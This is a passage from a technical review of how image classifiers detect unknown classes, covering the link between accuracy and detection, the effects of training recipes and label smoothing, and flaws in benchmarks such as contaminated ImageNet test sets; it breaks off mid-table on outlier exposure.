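A second experiment avoids this problem because all the networks learned the same 1,000 ImageNet classes. Vaze and colleagues tested several families of networks on 1,000 "hard" unknown classes, which are close in meaning to the known ones, and 1,000 "easy" ones, which are not. The correlation between accuracy and detection of unknown classes was 0.88 for the hard classes and 0.63 for the easy ones. Among the ResNets alone, it was 0.99 for the hard classes and 1.00 for the easy ones. A vision transformer did not fit the trend, but its pretraining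 had included some of the unknown classes.

ResNets differ mainly in size, so the last result shows that larger ones are both more accurate and better at detecting unknown classes. It can't show whether accuracy improves detection or whether size improves both. In a similar test of four ResNets trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the unknown dataset, the correlation between accuracy and detection was 0.97, but with only four networks, one unusual network could have changed that figure considerably.

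The largest survey, *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023), tested 525 publicly available ImageNet classifiers and also found a positive correlation between accuracy and detection. Detection improved with the ability to rank correct predictions above incorrect ones, and it consistently improved with distillation, which trains one network to imitate another's outputs. A subset of vision transformers beat every other model, whereas Vaze and colleagues had found no family that was remarkably better. Public classifiers differ in size, design and training at once, so this survey can't isolate the effect of accuracy either.

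### Strengthening the plain baseline

Vaze and colleagues then raised the accuracy of an ordinary classifier with standard techniques and checked whether AUROC followed. The table shows the main steps on TinyImageNet, with 20 known and 180 unknown classes. Each row from the third onwards keeps the changes above it:

| Training | Score | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 passes through the data | MSP | 64.3% | 68.9% |
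| The same network | Maximum logit | 64.3% | 69.6% |
| 200 passes, with gradually shrinking adjustments | Maximum logit | 77.7% | 74.8% |
| Stronger augmentation | Maximum logit | 79.8% | 76.6% |
| 600 passes | Maximum logit | 82.5% | 78.2% |
| Small adjustments at the start | Maximum logit | 82.5% | 78.4% |
| Label smoothing | Maximum logit | 84.2% | 83.0% |
| Ensemble of five networks | Maximum logit | 85.3% | 84.0% |

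Augmentation means training on altered copies of the images, such as rotated or recoloured ones. Vaze and colleagues chose the settings for augmentation and label smoothing by accuracy on held-out images from the known classes, so images from unknown classes did not influence the choice.

Accuracy and AUROC had a correlation of 0.93 across these experiments, but they did not rise in proportion. Doubling the number of passes and changing the size of the adjustments added 13.4 points of accuracy and 5.2 points of AUROC. Label smoothing added 1.7 points of accuracy but 4.6 points of AUROC, so it must have helped detection in some way besides raising accuracy.

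The relation looks weaker still across partitions. From the first row to the last, AUROC rose by about 0.7 points for each point of accuracy. In the earlier experiment with three methods, the ordinary network's accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.8 points over the five TinyImageNet partitions. At the same rate, AUROC would have had a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, but it was 1.4. Known classes that are hard to tell apart apparently lower accuracy without a proportionate drop in AUROC.

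The improved training had a large effect on the other benchmarks too. The figures are AUROC in percent:

| Method | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR+10 | CIFAR+50 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, 2018 | 97.8 | 88.6 | 67.7 | 81.6 | 80.5 | 57.7 |
| MSP, improved training | 98.6 | 96.0 | 90.1 | 95.6 | 94.0 | 82.7 |
| Maximum logit, improved training | 99.3 | 97.1 | 93.6 | 97.9 | 96.5 | 83.0 |
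| Counterfactual images, 2018 | 98.8 | 91.0 | 69.9 | 83.8 | 82.7 | 58.6 |
| Counterfactual images, improved training | 98.5 | 89.9 | 87.2 | 91.1 | 90.3 | 62.6 |
| ARPL+CS, as published | 99.7 | 96.7 | 91.0 | 97.1 | 95.1 | 78.2 |
| ARPL+CS, improved training | 99.2 | 96.8 | 93.9 | 98.1 | 96.7 | 82.5 |

The maximum logit with improved training beat the 2018 baseline by 15.6 points on average. Some of this gain only makes up for the baseline's short training. On TinyImageNet, MSP had already risen from 57.7% to 68.9% before any of the improvements (first row of the previous table).

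With the same improvements, ARPL+CS did no better than the plain baseline; their averages differed by 0.03 points. The counterfactual-image method had led MSP by 2.2 points on CIFAR-10 in 2018, but now trailed it by 2.9. This is good evidence that earlier papers had credited new methods with gains that came from better training.

The evidence that accuracy itself matters is weaker. Vaze and colleagues also compared ARPL with the maximum logit on bird photographs, using the same network design. Their accuracies were almost equal, at 85.9% and 86.2%, but the maximum logit's AUROC was 4.8 points higher on easy unknown species and 3.8 points higher on hard ones. On ImageNet, ARPL was slightly less accurate, but its AUROC was about one point higher.

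### The calibration argument

Vaze and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect the correlation:

1. Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, which means that its expected value is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones.
2. A network that minimises it on unlimited data is therefore perfectly calibrated.
3. A network with a lower test error is probably closer to this ideal, so it should be better calibrated.
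4. A well-calibrated network has low confidence where it is likely to be wrong. If low confidence also indicates a new class, more accurate networks should be better detectors.

The first two steps are sound, but they apply only to images from the same distribution as the training data. Two networks that give the same probabilities for every picture of a known class have the same accuracy, calibration error and expected loss, yet one may be much better at recognizing trucks as unknown.

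The third step often fails in practice. Guo and colleagues had already found that a deep ResNet was more accurate than LeNet but much worse calibrated. Krumpl and colleagues report a more extreme case in two ResNets of the same design. The one trained with the original recipe had an accuracy of 76.2% and an ECE of 3.6%, while the one trained with a newer recipe had an accuracy of 80.9% and an ECE of 41.3%.

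The same study gives little support for the fourth step. Across its 56 networks, the rank correlation between ECE and AUROC was −0.17, so better calibration was weakly associated with better detection. The correlation came almost entirely from networks trained on pictures altered to fool them, and the other groups showed little or none.

The argument also can't explain why the maximum logit beat MSP, because calibration doesn't depend on the overall level of the logits.

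Vaze and colleagues' other explanation fits the maximum logit better. They trained a network on six CIFAR-10 classes and tracked the length of its feature vectors, which is the square root of the sum of the squared values. Known and unknown images started with vectors of similar length, but the vectors of known images grew much more. Length alone was a good score for telling the two apart. Longer vectors widen the gaps between logits. Wider gaps lower the loss only on images the network labels correctly, so training tends to keep the vectors of difficult images short. If the network responds to an unknown image as it does to a difficult one, the vector will be short and the logits low.

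This explanation depends on how training shapes the features, so a training recipe that raised accuracy while keeping all the feature vectors short should make detection worse.

### A gain that involves no unknown images

Accuracy can also raise AUROC simply by changing the mix of known images. Mislabelled known images tend to have low MSPs, so they are hard to tell from unknown ones. If A is the accuracy, then:

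AUROC = A × AUROC for correctly labelled images + (1 − A) × AUROC for mislabelled images

Krumpl and colleagues measured an average AUROC for MSP of 90.7% on correctly classified images and 67.7% on misclassified ones. With these averages, raising accuracy from 76% to 81% raises the overall AUROC from 85.2% to 86.3%, even though the classifier treats every unknown image as before. The same rise in accuracy doesn't change the AUROC of a score such as GRAM, which does equally well on both groups.

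Krumpl and colleagues examined the two groups separately to see whether this explains the relation between accuracy and detection. AUROC followed the same pattern in both groups as accuracy increased, so the changing mix can't be the whole explanation. They note that an earlier study of mislabelled training data, by Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, found a strong correlation that came almost entirely from the correctly labelled images.

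### Conflicting results on label smoothing

Label smoothing sets the training target for class k to

tₖ = (1 − α) × (1 if k is the right class, otherwise 0) + α/K

With label smoothing at α = 0.1 and five classes, the target is 92% for the right class and 2% for each of the others. Label smoothing produced the largest gain in AUROC for its accuracy in the TinyImageNet table. But when Vaze and colleagues tuned α on the other standard benchmarks, the best value was zero, which means no smoothing. On TinyImageNet the best value was 0.9, which under the same formula gives the right class a target of only 14.5% and each of the other 19 classes 4.5%. Their evidence for label smoothing on these benchmarks therefore comes from one dataset and a very strong setting.

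Lee and Cheon (2020), in *Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks*, found the opposite. They trained networks on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with different values of α and took the unknown images from other datasets. Label smoothing lowered AUROC at every value of α, and larger values lowered it more. At the value with the lowest ECE, the networks were always more accurate and better calibrated than without smoothing, but worse at detection. This contradicts the conclusion of the calibration argument.

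Outlier exposure trains a network to give uniform predictions on unfamiliar images. Lee and Cheon argue that label smoothing partly teaches the same response to known images, which makes known and unfamiliar images harder to separate.

They also showed that detection can change a lot while accuracy hardly does. Outlier exposure improved detection but reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 76.6% to 75.6%. They then trained a second network on the known images only, with the first network's predictions as part of its targets. The second network reached 76.8% accuracy and kept the improved detection. It apparently learned to detect unknown classes from the targets for the wrong classes.

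Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, explain a related harm, which concerns wrong labels on known classes. Cross-entropy training pushes logit k down in proportion to pₖ − tₖ. Compared with ordinary targets, label smoothing changes this push on the top logit by:

- α(1 − 1/K) if the predicted label is right
- −α/K if it is wrong

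With five classes and α = 0.1, these are 0.08 and −0.02. Smoothing therefore pushes the top logit down when the prediction is right and slightly up when it is wrong, which narrows the gap in confidence between right and wrong predictions.

To test the effect of label smoothing, Xia and colleagues trained a ResNet and a vision transformer on ImageNet, varying only the smoothing strength α. Smoothing slightly reduced the error when the network had to label every image, but made it worse at rejecting its own mistakes. To keep errors to 1% of accepted images, every ImageNet network trained with label smoothing had to reject nearly all images. Rescaling the logits after training largely restored the networks' ability to reject their mistakes.

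The same mechanism could harm detection of unknown classes, because it lowers the top logits of well-learned known images. That would fit Lee and Cheon's result but not the gain on TinyImageNet. The two experiments used different networks, known classes, sources of unknown images and smoothing strengths, and neither shows which difference reversed the effect.

### One network design, 56 training recipes

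To isolate the effect of the training recipe, Krumpl and colleagues used one design, ResNet-50, for all 56 networks and included no recipe designed for detection. They tested 21 detectors on eight sets of unfamiliar images, which ranged from classes similar to ImageNet's to handwritten digits and artificial patterns. A selection of the networks shows how loosely accuracy, calibration and detection are related:

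| Training recipe | Accuracy | ECE | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, strength 3 | 62.9% | 9.1% | 79.9% |
| Adversarial training, strength 0 | 75.9% | 3.5% | 88.9% |
| AugMix | 77.6% | 1.9% | 89.7% |
| MixUp | 77.6% | 20.4% | 84.1% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 18.8% | 79.7% |
| timm A2 | 79.9% | 8.8% | 86.7% |
| timm D | 80.0% | 3.0% | 83.5% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9% | 41.3% | 74.3% |

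Adversarial training uses pictures altered to make the network fail, so with an alteration strength of zero it is ordinary training. AugMix blends distorted copies of one picture and keeps its label, while MixUp blends two pictures and their labels. The timm and TorchVision recipes come from two widely used software libraries. TorchVision 2 combines MixUp, CutMix, label smoothing and other techniques. It produced the most accurate of the 56 networks, but that network had the second-lowest mean AUROC.

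AugMix and MixUp gave almost the same accuracy but differed by more than five points in AUROC. Calibration doesn't explain the differences in detection either, because timm D was much better calibrated than timm A2 but worse at detection.

Krumpl and colleagues describe an overall pattern in which AUROC rises and then falls as accuracy increases. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38 for networks up to the accuracy of the original recipe, −0.08 for networks above it, and 0.04 for all the networks together.

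These figures are not directly comparable with Vaze and colleagues' 0.95. A correlation of 0.04 would not be significant with only 56 points, but Krumpl and colleagues report it as highly significant, so they must have calculated it over the thousands of individual combinations of network, detector and test set. Differences between detectors and between test sets then bring the correlation closer to zero, even if accuracy matters for some of them. The rise is also hard to interpret because it comes mainly from adversarial training, which both lowers accuracy and narrows the gaps between logits.

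Comparisons within one training recipe are more informative, and they give mixed results. MoCo v3 first learns features without labels, and training it for 100, 300 and 1,000 passes raised accuracy from 69.0% to 72.8% and 74.6%. Mean AUROC also rose, from 84.1% to 85.3% and 85.6%. With PixMix, an augmentation method, doubling training from 90 to 180 passes raised accuracy from 77.4% to 78.2% but lowered mean AUROC from 88.1% to 87.3%.

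Some training recipes harm detection because of how they change the features. MixUp, CutMix and TorchVision 2 made the feature vectors progressively shorter and less varied, and the maximum logits of known and unknown images overlapped more. With photographs of wild species as the unknown images, the FPR95 of the maximum logit rose from 30.6% with the original recipe to 57.7% with MixUp, 70.9% with CutMix and 77.5% with TorchVision 2. This fits Vaze and colleagues' explanation that detection depends on known images having longer features.

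The result also helps reconcile the two studies. Vaze and colleagues' ResNets differed in size, and their improved baseline relied mostly on longer training and on augmentation that doesn't change the labels. In Krumpl and colleagues' study, such augmentation did little harm. RandAugment, the method Vaze and colleagues used, gave a mean AUROC of 88.8%, almost the same as ordinary training. The largest drops came mostly from training recipes that mix images and labels, although some other networks, including one with frozen random filters, also performed poorly.

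According to Krumpl and colleagues, Wang and colleagues found a negative correlation between accuracy and detection at large scale. Krumpl and colleagues attribute this to experiments on outlier exposure that used a narrow choice of networks and so missed the rise in detection at lower accuracies. Wang and colleagues report that outlier exposure, the best method on standard benchmarks, performs poorly at large scale, while scores that depend on the size of the features do consistently well.

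### Matching the detector to the network

The effect of a training recipe also depends on the detector. On the wild species, ReAct, which caps unusually large feature values, did far better than the maximum logit with the original recipe, with an FPR95 of 16.8%, but worse with TorchVision 2, with an FPR95 of 88.6%. Krumpl and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in AUROC each factor explained. The type of unfamiliar image accounted for 34%, the particular pairing of network and detector for 21%, the network alone for 10%, and the detector alone for 7%.

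They also tested four vision transformers trained only on ImageNet, to avoid exposure to the unknown classes. These were more accurate than the ResNets but no better at detection. Detectors that reshape the features did much worse on the transformers, while those based on distances or feature statistics still worked fairly well. Four networks are too few to draw conclusions about transformers in general, but the results suggest that accuracy alone doesn't explain the high scores of some transformers in other studies.

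Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier looked for a property of the trained network that predicts which detectors will work. They varied the training method, the network design and the training dataset (CIFAR-10, one of two versions of CIFAR-100, or TinyImageNet). They measured neural collapse, the tendency of each class's features to cluster around their average while the averages spread out evenly. Detectors tended to rank similarly on networks with similar collapse, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.70. The association remained after they controlled for performance on the known classes, so accuracy doesn't explain it. When collapse was strong, the best detectors tended to be those that compare an image with class averages or with the boundaries between classes.

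They also used these measurements to choose detectors without any unknown images. They fitted a model to one type of convolutional network and used it to shortlist detectors for each network of another type. The best detector on the shortlist came closer to the best one available than any single fixed detector did, reducing the average shortfall by 55% to 80%. However, this comparison favours the shortlist, because a user without unknown images can't tell which detector on it is the best.

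## Unknown images that differ in more than their class

In Krumpl and colleagues' study of 56 ImageNet networks, the type of unknown image explained more of the variation in AUROC than the network or the detector did. Images from another dataset usually differ from the known ones in more than their class. The photographers may have framed objects more tightly, the colours may be duller, or the software that shrank the pictures may have blurred them. JPEG compression can also leave traces, because it stores a picture in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels.

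A detector can pass a cross-dataset test because of a property that makes it worse in use. A program that only checks for colour can separate CIFAR-10 from MNIST, and one that only measures sharpness could detect unknown images that are slightly blurred. But the sharpness program would also reject a cat photographed with a cheap camera, which a classifier should normally still label. Li and colleagues point out that many users would want a model to handle images from a different hospital, not merely flag them as different.

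### House numbers against CIFAR-100

A deep ensemble that Carlotti and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 was better at detecting SVHN's house numbers than CIFAR-100's photographs, which come from the same source as CIFAR-10. The table compares it with two other methods. It gives AUROC in percent, with the standard deviation over four training runs:

| Method | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 96.3 ± 0.6 | 90.7 ± 0.1 |
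| Carlotti and colleagues' density-based method | 96.6 ± 0.3 | 90.0 ± 0.1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 88.0 ± 2.2 | 88.3 ± 0.3 |

The ensemble put 3.7% of the pairs of known and unknown images in the wrong order when the unknown images came from SVHN, and 9.3% when they came from CIFAR-100. Dropout did about equally well on both, so not every method benefits from the extra differences. The results of all three methods also varied more between runs on SVHN, although it has more test images. This may be because training on animals and vehicles does little to determine how a network responds to house numbers, so the response depends partly on chance.

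The ensemble's advantage on SVHN can't be attributed to appearance alone, because SVHN's house numbers are also further from CIFAR-10 in meaning. A very different appearance also doesn't always make unknown images easier to detect. Vaze and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100 and scored images by the maximum logit. AUROC was 83.3% for house numbers and 77.7% for CIFAR-10, but only 73.5% for random noise, which looks least like a photograph.

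Changing only one aspect of an image gives clearer evidence. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) tested 40 detection methods on medical and industrial images, some of which contained artefacts. Detection changed with the colour of the artefact, and dropped more for feature-based methods than for confidence-based ones. The study also used colour-swapped copies to rule out other differences between the images. The experiment shows that colour can change whether a detector flags an image, although these artefacts are not new classes.

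### OpenOOD's near and far groups

The first version of the *OpenOOD* benchmark used differences in style to separate near datasets from far ones. With CIFAR-100 as the known dataset, the near group contains CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, and the far group contains handwritten digits, clothing, textures and scenes. The benchmark leaves out 2,502 TinyImageNet images and 1,305 scenes whose content overlaps with the known classes.

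Style and meaning can conflict in this scheme. When MNIST digits are the known dataset, pictures of clothing are in the near group because they have a similar background, although clothes and digits are very different in meaning.

Zhang and colleagues note that most unknown datasets in earlier papers would fall in the far group. In the newer version, every near group includes a dataset from the same source as the known images, such as CIFAR-100 for CIFAR-10. Averaging the two groups would hide a gap like the one between the ensemble's results on SVHN and CIFAR-100.

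### What remains after splitting one dataset

Splitting CIFAR-10 into known and unknown classes removes most of these differences in style, because all ten classes come from the same source. But backgrounds still vary with the class, and most ships, for example, are on water. If the known classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat and deer, a detector might reject ships because few training images show water. It would then also tend to reject a bird on a lake. Or the network might treat the blue background as sky and label the ship an airplane with high confidence. In either case, the result partly measures the response to the background.

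CIFAR-10 pictures are also very small. Vaze and colleagues tested with bird pictures of 448 by 448 pixels, which have 196 times as many pixels. Details such as the colour of a bird's feet can disappear at the smaller size. One remedy is ImageNet-10, which *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes as imitating the classes of CIFAR-10 at a higher resolution.

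Higher resolution still doesn't settle what counts as a new class. Vaze and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier trained on Labradors and British Shorthair cats. A poodle is unknown if the classes are breeds, but known if they are dogs and cats. The training pictures fit both interpretations, so a detector that accepts the poodle hasn't necessarily made a mistake. CIFAR-10 splits have the same weakness, because a few broad classes give little indication of which differences matter. Training on a hundred bird species makes it much clearer that each class is a species.

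### The Semantic Shift Benchmark

Vaze and colleagues built the Semantic Shift Benchmark to test for new classes while limiting other differences. It has four parts, each with easier and harder unknown classes.

For birds, they used a dataset of 200 species in which every picture has labels for 312 visual attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. They described each species by a list m of how often each attribute occurs, and measured the similarity of two species as

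similarity = (m₁ · m₂) / (‖m₁‖ × ‖m₂‖)

Suppose there were only three attributes, and they appeared in 90%, 10% and 80% of a known species' pictures. An unknown species with 80%, 20% and 90% would have a similarity of 0.99 to it, while one with 10%, 90% and 20% would have a similarity of 0.30. Vaze and colleagues ranked each unknown species by its similarity to the closest known one. They tried a million random choices of 100 known species and kept the one that gave the hardest test.

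They used different rules for the other three parts:

- **Aircraft:** The easy unknown classes come from manufacturers with no known aircraft. The harder ones share a manufacturer or even a family with a known class, as the A330-200 and A330-300 do.
- **Cars:** The easy unknown classes share a make with a known car but are different models. The hard ones have the same make and model but a different body type or year.
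- **ImageNet:** The difficulty of an unknown class depends on its distance from the 1,000 known classes in a tree of concepts.

With the maximum logit as the score, AUROC was clearly lower for the harder classes:

| Known classes | Easy unknown classes | Hard unknown classes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bird species | 88.3% | 79.3% |
| 50 aircraft | 90.7% | 82.3% |
| 1,000 ImageNet classes | 78.7% | 72.8% |

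Within each row, the network and the known images are the same, and all the unknown images come from one collection. The drop is therefore good evidence that similarity between classes matters, though backgrounds may contribute. Seabirds, for instance, may be easy to reject partly because their photos show the sea in the background.

The rules have weaknesses. Vaze and colleagues acknowledge that cars with similar names don't always look similar. If a model hardly changed between two years, a picture may not be enough to show that the car is from the unknown year. For ImageNet, Vaze and colleagues added up the distances to all 1,000 known classes instead of using the distance to the closest one, so an unknown class can count as easy even if it is very close to one known class, provided it is far from most of the others.

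### Three protocols within ImageNet

Palechor and colleagues criticise both the mixing of datasets, which can make rejection too easy, and random splits. They drew known and unknown classes from the usual 1,000 ImageNet classes, using the same tree of concepts to control how similar they are. All the test images come from ImageNet's validation set, the 50,000 labelled pictures that researchers normally use for testing. The protocols also include "negative" classes, which a network may learn to reject during training:

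| Protocol | Known classes | Negative classes | Unknown classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 116 kinds of dog | 67 other four-legged animals | 166 classes that are not animals |
| 2 | 30 hunting dogs | 31 other hunting dogs | 55 other four-legged animals |
| 3 | 151 animals, plants and objects | 97 of the same kinds | 164 of the same kinds |

The first protocol should make unknown classes easy to reject but known ones hard to label, since many dog breeds look alike. The third should do the opposite. Palechor and colleagues found that training with negative classes helped networks reject new pictures of those classes but helped much less with unknown classes, especially in the second and third protocols.

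Bisgin and colleagues then ran a larger comparison on the same protocols. They combined three ways of training a network with five ways of scoring its outputs, including MSP, the maximum logit and OpenMax. The table shows the share of known images that were accepted with the right label when 10% of unknown images were accepted, followed by the AUROC of two simple scores from an ordinary network:

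| Protocol | Ordinary network with MSP | Best of the 15 combinations | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 69% | 88.1% | 96.9% |
| 2 | 44% | 50% | 77.3% | 85.2% |
| 3 | 54% | 57% | 80.1% | 83.6% |

The best combination gained 14 points in the first protocol but only 3 in the third. Even the 3-point gain is probably an overestimate, because it was picked as the best of 15 results on the test images. Bisgin and colleagues conclude that no method reasonably improves on MSP when known and unknown classes are similar. The newer methods would have looked much better in a test with only dissimilar classes.

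The protocols don't isolate similarity completely, because the known classes change too. With MSP, the second protocol has a lower AUROC than the third, although the third has the most similar unknown classes. A likely reason is that the second protocol's network, which is trained on 30 breeds of hunting dog, often splits its probability among several breeds, which lowers its confidence on known images. With the maximum logit, the AUROCs follow the intended order.

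### Known classes among the unknown images

Controlling the class names doesn't guarantee that the images match them. A photograph from a collection of scenes may contain a chair, and a species may appear under two names. If chair is a known class, a detector that accepts the photograph is right, but the test counts this as an error. When a share c of the supposedly unknown images show known classes, the measured FPR95 is:

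(1 − c) × (share of unknown images accepted) + c × (share of known images among them accepted)

If 20% of the images labeled unknown actually show a known class, a detector that rejects every truly unknown image and accepts 95% of known ones gets an FPR95 of 19% instead of zero.

*In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Mueller and Hein, 2023) checked samples from older ImageNet test sets for supposedly unknown images that contain known classes. It also introduced NINCO, a hand-checked set of 5,879 images from 64 unknown classes. It found that many detectors work better than previously thought when contaminated images no longer count as errors. But many combinations of detector and classifier failed even simple checks, so contamination was not the only cause of poor results.

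The samples show how common the problem was. Bitterwolf and colleagues drew 400 images from each of 11 test sets, and only 2,715 of the 4,400 remained after cleaning. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, compared the full sets with the cleaned samples, using EVA-02, a large and accurate vision transformer. The table shows six of the sets, with the lowest FPR95 that any of 21 detectors achieved:

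| Unknown images | Removed from the sample | FPR95, full set | FPR95, cleaned sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 4% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| Textures | 28% | 21.2% | 9.7% |
| Places (scenes) | 62% | 25.3% | 9.2% |
| Species | 57% | 40.2% | 15.1% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, easy ImageNet classes | 62% | 30.0% | 7.3% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, hard ImageNet classes | 48% | 33.1% | 24.0% |

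Across all 11 sets, cleaning reduced the average FPR95 from 22.6% to 12.2%. In the Semantic Shift Benchmark, it also widened the gap between easy and hard classes, from 3 points on the full sets to almost 17 on the cleaned samples. Contamination had hidden most of the effect the benchmark was designed to measure. The cleaned samples contain only 151 and 208 images, but sampling error alone cannot explain a gap that large.

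Contamination can also make a far dataset appear harder than a near one. The full Textures set, a far dataset in OpenOOD, was harder for EVA-02 than NINCO, a near dataset (21.2% against 16.9%), but the cleaned Textures sample was easier than NINCO.

The removed images were not all obvious examples of known classes. If the sample from Places is typical, the detectors accepted only about 35% of the images that cleaning would remove. This estimate is rough because the best detector was different before and after cleaning. A known object may take up only a small part of a scene, and some users might want to reject such a picture. Cleaning removes every image that contains a known object, so the question of whether to reject these pictures does not arise.

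### Unknown classes among the known images

The known images contain errors too. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) checked all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and that 3.8% of the images contained no object from the 1,000 classes. Estimates of the error rate vary with the method. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) estimates about 20%, while Rozumnyi and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about 6%.

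Even if only 3.8% of the images labelled as known show unknown classes, they can distort FPR95, because its threshold is set to reject the lowest-scoring 5% of images labelled as known. A perfect detector would give the mislabelled images the lowest scores. They would fill most of that 5%, so the threshold would reject only about 1.2% of the images that really show known classes. It would be lower than intended, and more unknown images would pass it.

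Rozumnyi and colleagues turned these errors into a test set. They started with the 2,597 images that Volkov and colleagues hadn't assigned to any class, either because they were uncertain or because they saw no known object. For each image, the annotators had five kinds of evidence:

- a description by GPT-5.4, a model that can interpret images
- the results of a reverse image search
- the original ImageNet label
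- the known classes that a vision-language model ranked as closest to the image
- known classes that people often confuse with the original label

Two annotators judged each image independently. To count it as unknown, they had to name what it showed and find no known object anywhere in the picture. If they disagreed, a third annotator joined them, and they marked the image as ambiguous and left it out unless all three reached a consensus.

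This process confirmed 655 images from 522 unknown classes. One shows a Denison barb, a fish that ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray. Another 962 images contained a known class, and 980 remained ambiguous. Of the 474 images that Volkov and colleagues had marked as showing no known class, the new annotators confirmed only 205 and found known objects in 197. The extra evidence was necessary because even a careful second check had missed many known objects.

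The resulting test set, Fi-ImageNet-1k, is much harder than earlier ones. With EVA-02 and the best detector for each set, FPR95 was 65.0%, which is 3.8 times the 16.9% on NINCO. The sampling error is under 4 points in either direction, so the small number of images doesn't explain the gap. For a ResNet-50, which does much worse than EVA-02 on NINCO, the ratio was only 1.4 (80.2% against 59.4%). The ranking of test sets also depends on the measure. One older set was slightly harder than Fi-ImageNet-1k by AUROC (83.3% against 84.2%), though its AUROC rose to 91.3% after cleaning.

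Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested vision-language models such as CLIP. They added other names to the list of known class names and rejected images that matched an added name better than a known one. When the added names were close relatives of each known class, as suggested by GPT-5.4, the average FPR95 over eight models was 58.6%. It fell to 13.8% when they added the correct names of the 522 unknown classes. A user wouldn't have that list, but the result shows that the models' features contain much of the information needed to tell unknown images from known ones.

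### Are labelling errors a fair sample of the unknown?

Every picture in Fi-ImageNet-1k had passed a human check as an example of a known class, so the dataset lacks unknown images that nobody would confuse with a known class. Rozumnyi and colleagues present this as an advantage because it makes the test difficult. But it also means that the 65% figure does not estimate how often a detector would accept unknown images in general. A wildlife camera, for example, would also photograph many animals that are easy to reject.

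The sample better represents uses where people choose the pictures. Someone who sends a photograph to a program that identifies fish has already decided that it shows a fish, and may have a particular species in mind. So the unknown images that reach the program will include many that a person could mistake for a known class.

The selection has an advantage over choosing images that a network gets wrong. ImageNet-O, an older test set, contains unknown images that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence, so it is biased against that network and probably against similar ones. Human labelling errors don't favour one detector over another so directly. But leaving out the 980 ambiguous images may make Fi-ImageNet-1k easier than the full set of unknown images in ImageNet's validation set.

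Rozumnyi and colleagues suggest another reason NINCO is easier. Its images come from outside the process that produced ImageNet's validation set, so they may differ in appearance in ways that make them easier to detect. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from this and how much from the choice of confusing images. Close relatives of the original class, such as another breed of dog, make up 358 of the 655 images. With the vision-language models and a score like MSP, the average FPR95 was 83.1% on these, 75.6% on the other 297 and 60.9% on NINCO, so close relatives explain only part of the gap. The other 297 images don't isolate the effect of appearance either, because they had also been mistaken for known classes.

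A more serious problem is that some of the 522 classes may not be unknown to the networks. If people labelled a Denison barb as an electric ray in the validation set, they may have made the same mistake in the training set. A network could then have learned to call this fish an electric ray, and its confidence would reflect those wrong labels. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* describes a check in which about 90% of training labels agreed with a model's predictions, which leaves room for many such errors. It also mentions duplicate images in the training and validation sets. Searching the training images for the 522 classes would show how many of them appear there under a wrong label.

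## Exposure to the unknown classes before the test

If ImageNet's training set contains Denison barbs labelled as electric rays, a network trained on it has been exposed to an "unknown" class by accident. Researchers also expose networks to such classes deliberately. They may train a network to reject examples of them, tune a detector on them, or start from a network pretrained on a much larger dataset. These practices can be legitimate, but they change what a good score means.

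### Training on stand-ins

Stand-ins are training images from outside the known classes. Papers also call them background, negative or outlier images. One way to use them is to give the classifier an extra output for "none of the known classes", as Neal and colleagues did with their generated images. Another is to keep only the K known outputs and train the network to be uncertain about the stand-ins. Dhamija and colleagues do this with the entropic open-set loss:

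known image of class c: loss = −log p_c

stand-in: loss = −(log p₁ + … + log p_K)/K

The first line is ordinary cross-entropy. The second is lowest when every class has probability 1/K, where it equals log K.

Suppose a bus is among the stand-ins and gets the same logits as the truck: 5 for automobile, 2 for airplane, 0.5 for deer, 0 for cat and −1 for bird. Its loss is 3.77, and the minimum for five classes is 1.61. Training lowers each logit in proportion to pₖ − 1/K, so it lowers the automobile logit with a strength of 0.73 and raises the other four with strengths of 0.15 to 0.20, until all five are equal.

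Equal logits of any size would minimise this loss, but in practice the feature vectors also shrink. If the last layer adds no constants, a feature vector of zeros makes every logit zero, which minimises the loss. Dhamija and colleagues trained a digit classifier with handwritten letters as stand-ins for unknown classes. On unknown images, the average length of the feature vector fell from 32.3 to 1.5, and the average entropy rose from 0.32 to 1.98, close to the maximum of 2.30. For known digits, the average length was 50.1.

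*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* trains an existing classifier for ten more passes, applying the same loss to stand-ins with a weight of 0.5. For CIFAR classifiers, the stand-ins were web images from 80 Million Tiny Images. The average AUROC of MSP over several unknown datasets rose from 89.3% to 97.8% with CIFAR-10 as the known dataset, and from 73.1% to 87.9% with CIFAR-100.

The paper requires the training images that stand in for unknown classes to be disjoint from the test images, so it removed every stand-in that also appears in CIFAR. This doesn't remove other photographs of the same classes. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained with these stand-ins may already have learned to reject pickup trucks, in which case the pickup trucks in CIFAR-100 would test it on new pictures rather than a new class.

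### How closely the stand-ins must resemble the unknowns

The digit experiment shows how much the choice of test images matters. The table gives the share of digits that the network accepted and labelled correctly when 1% of unknown images passed:

| Unknown images | Ordinary training | Entropic loss, handwritten letters as stand-ins |
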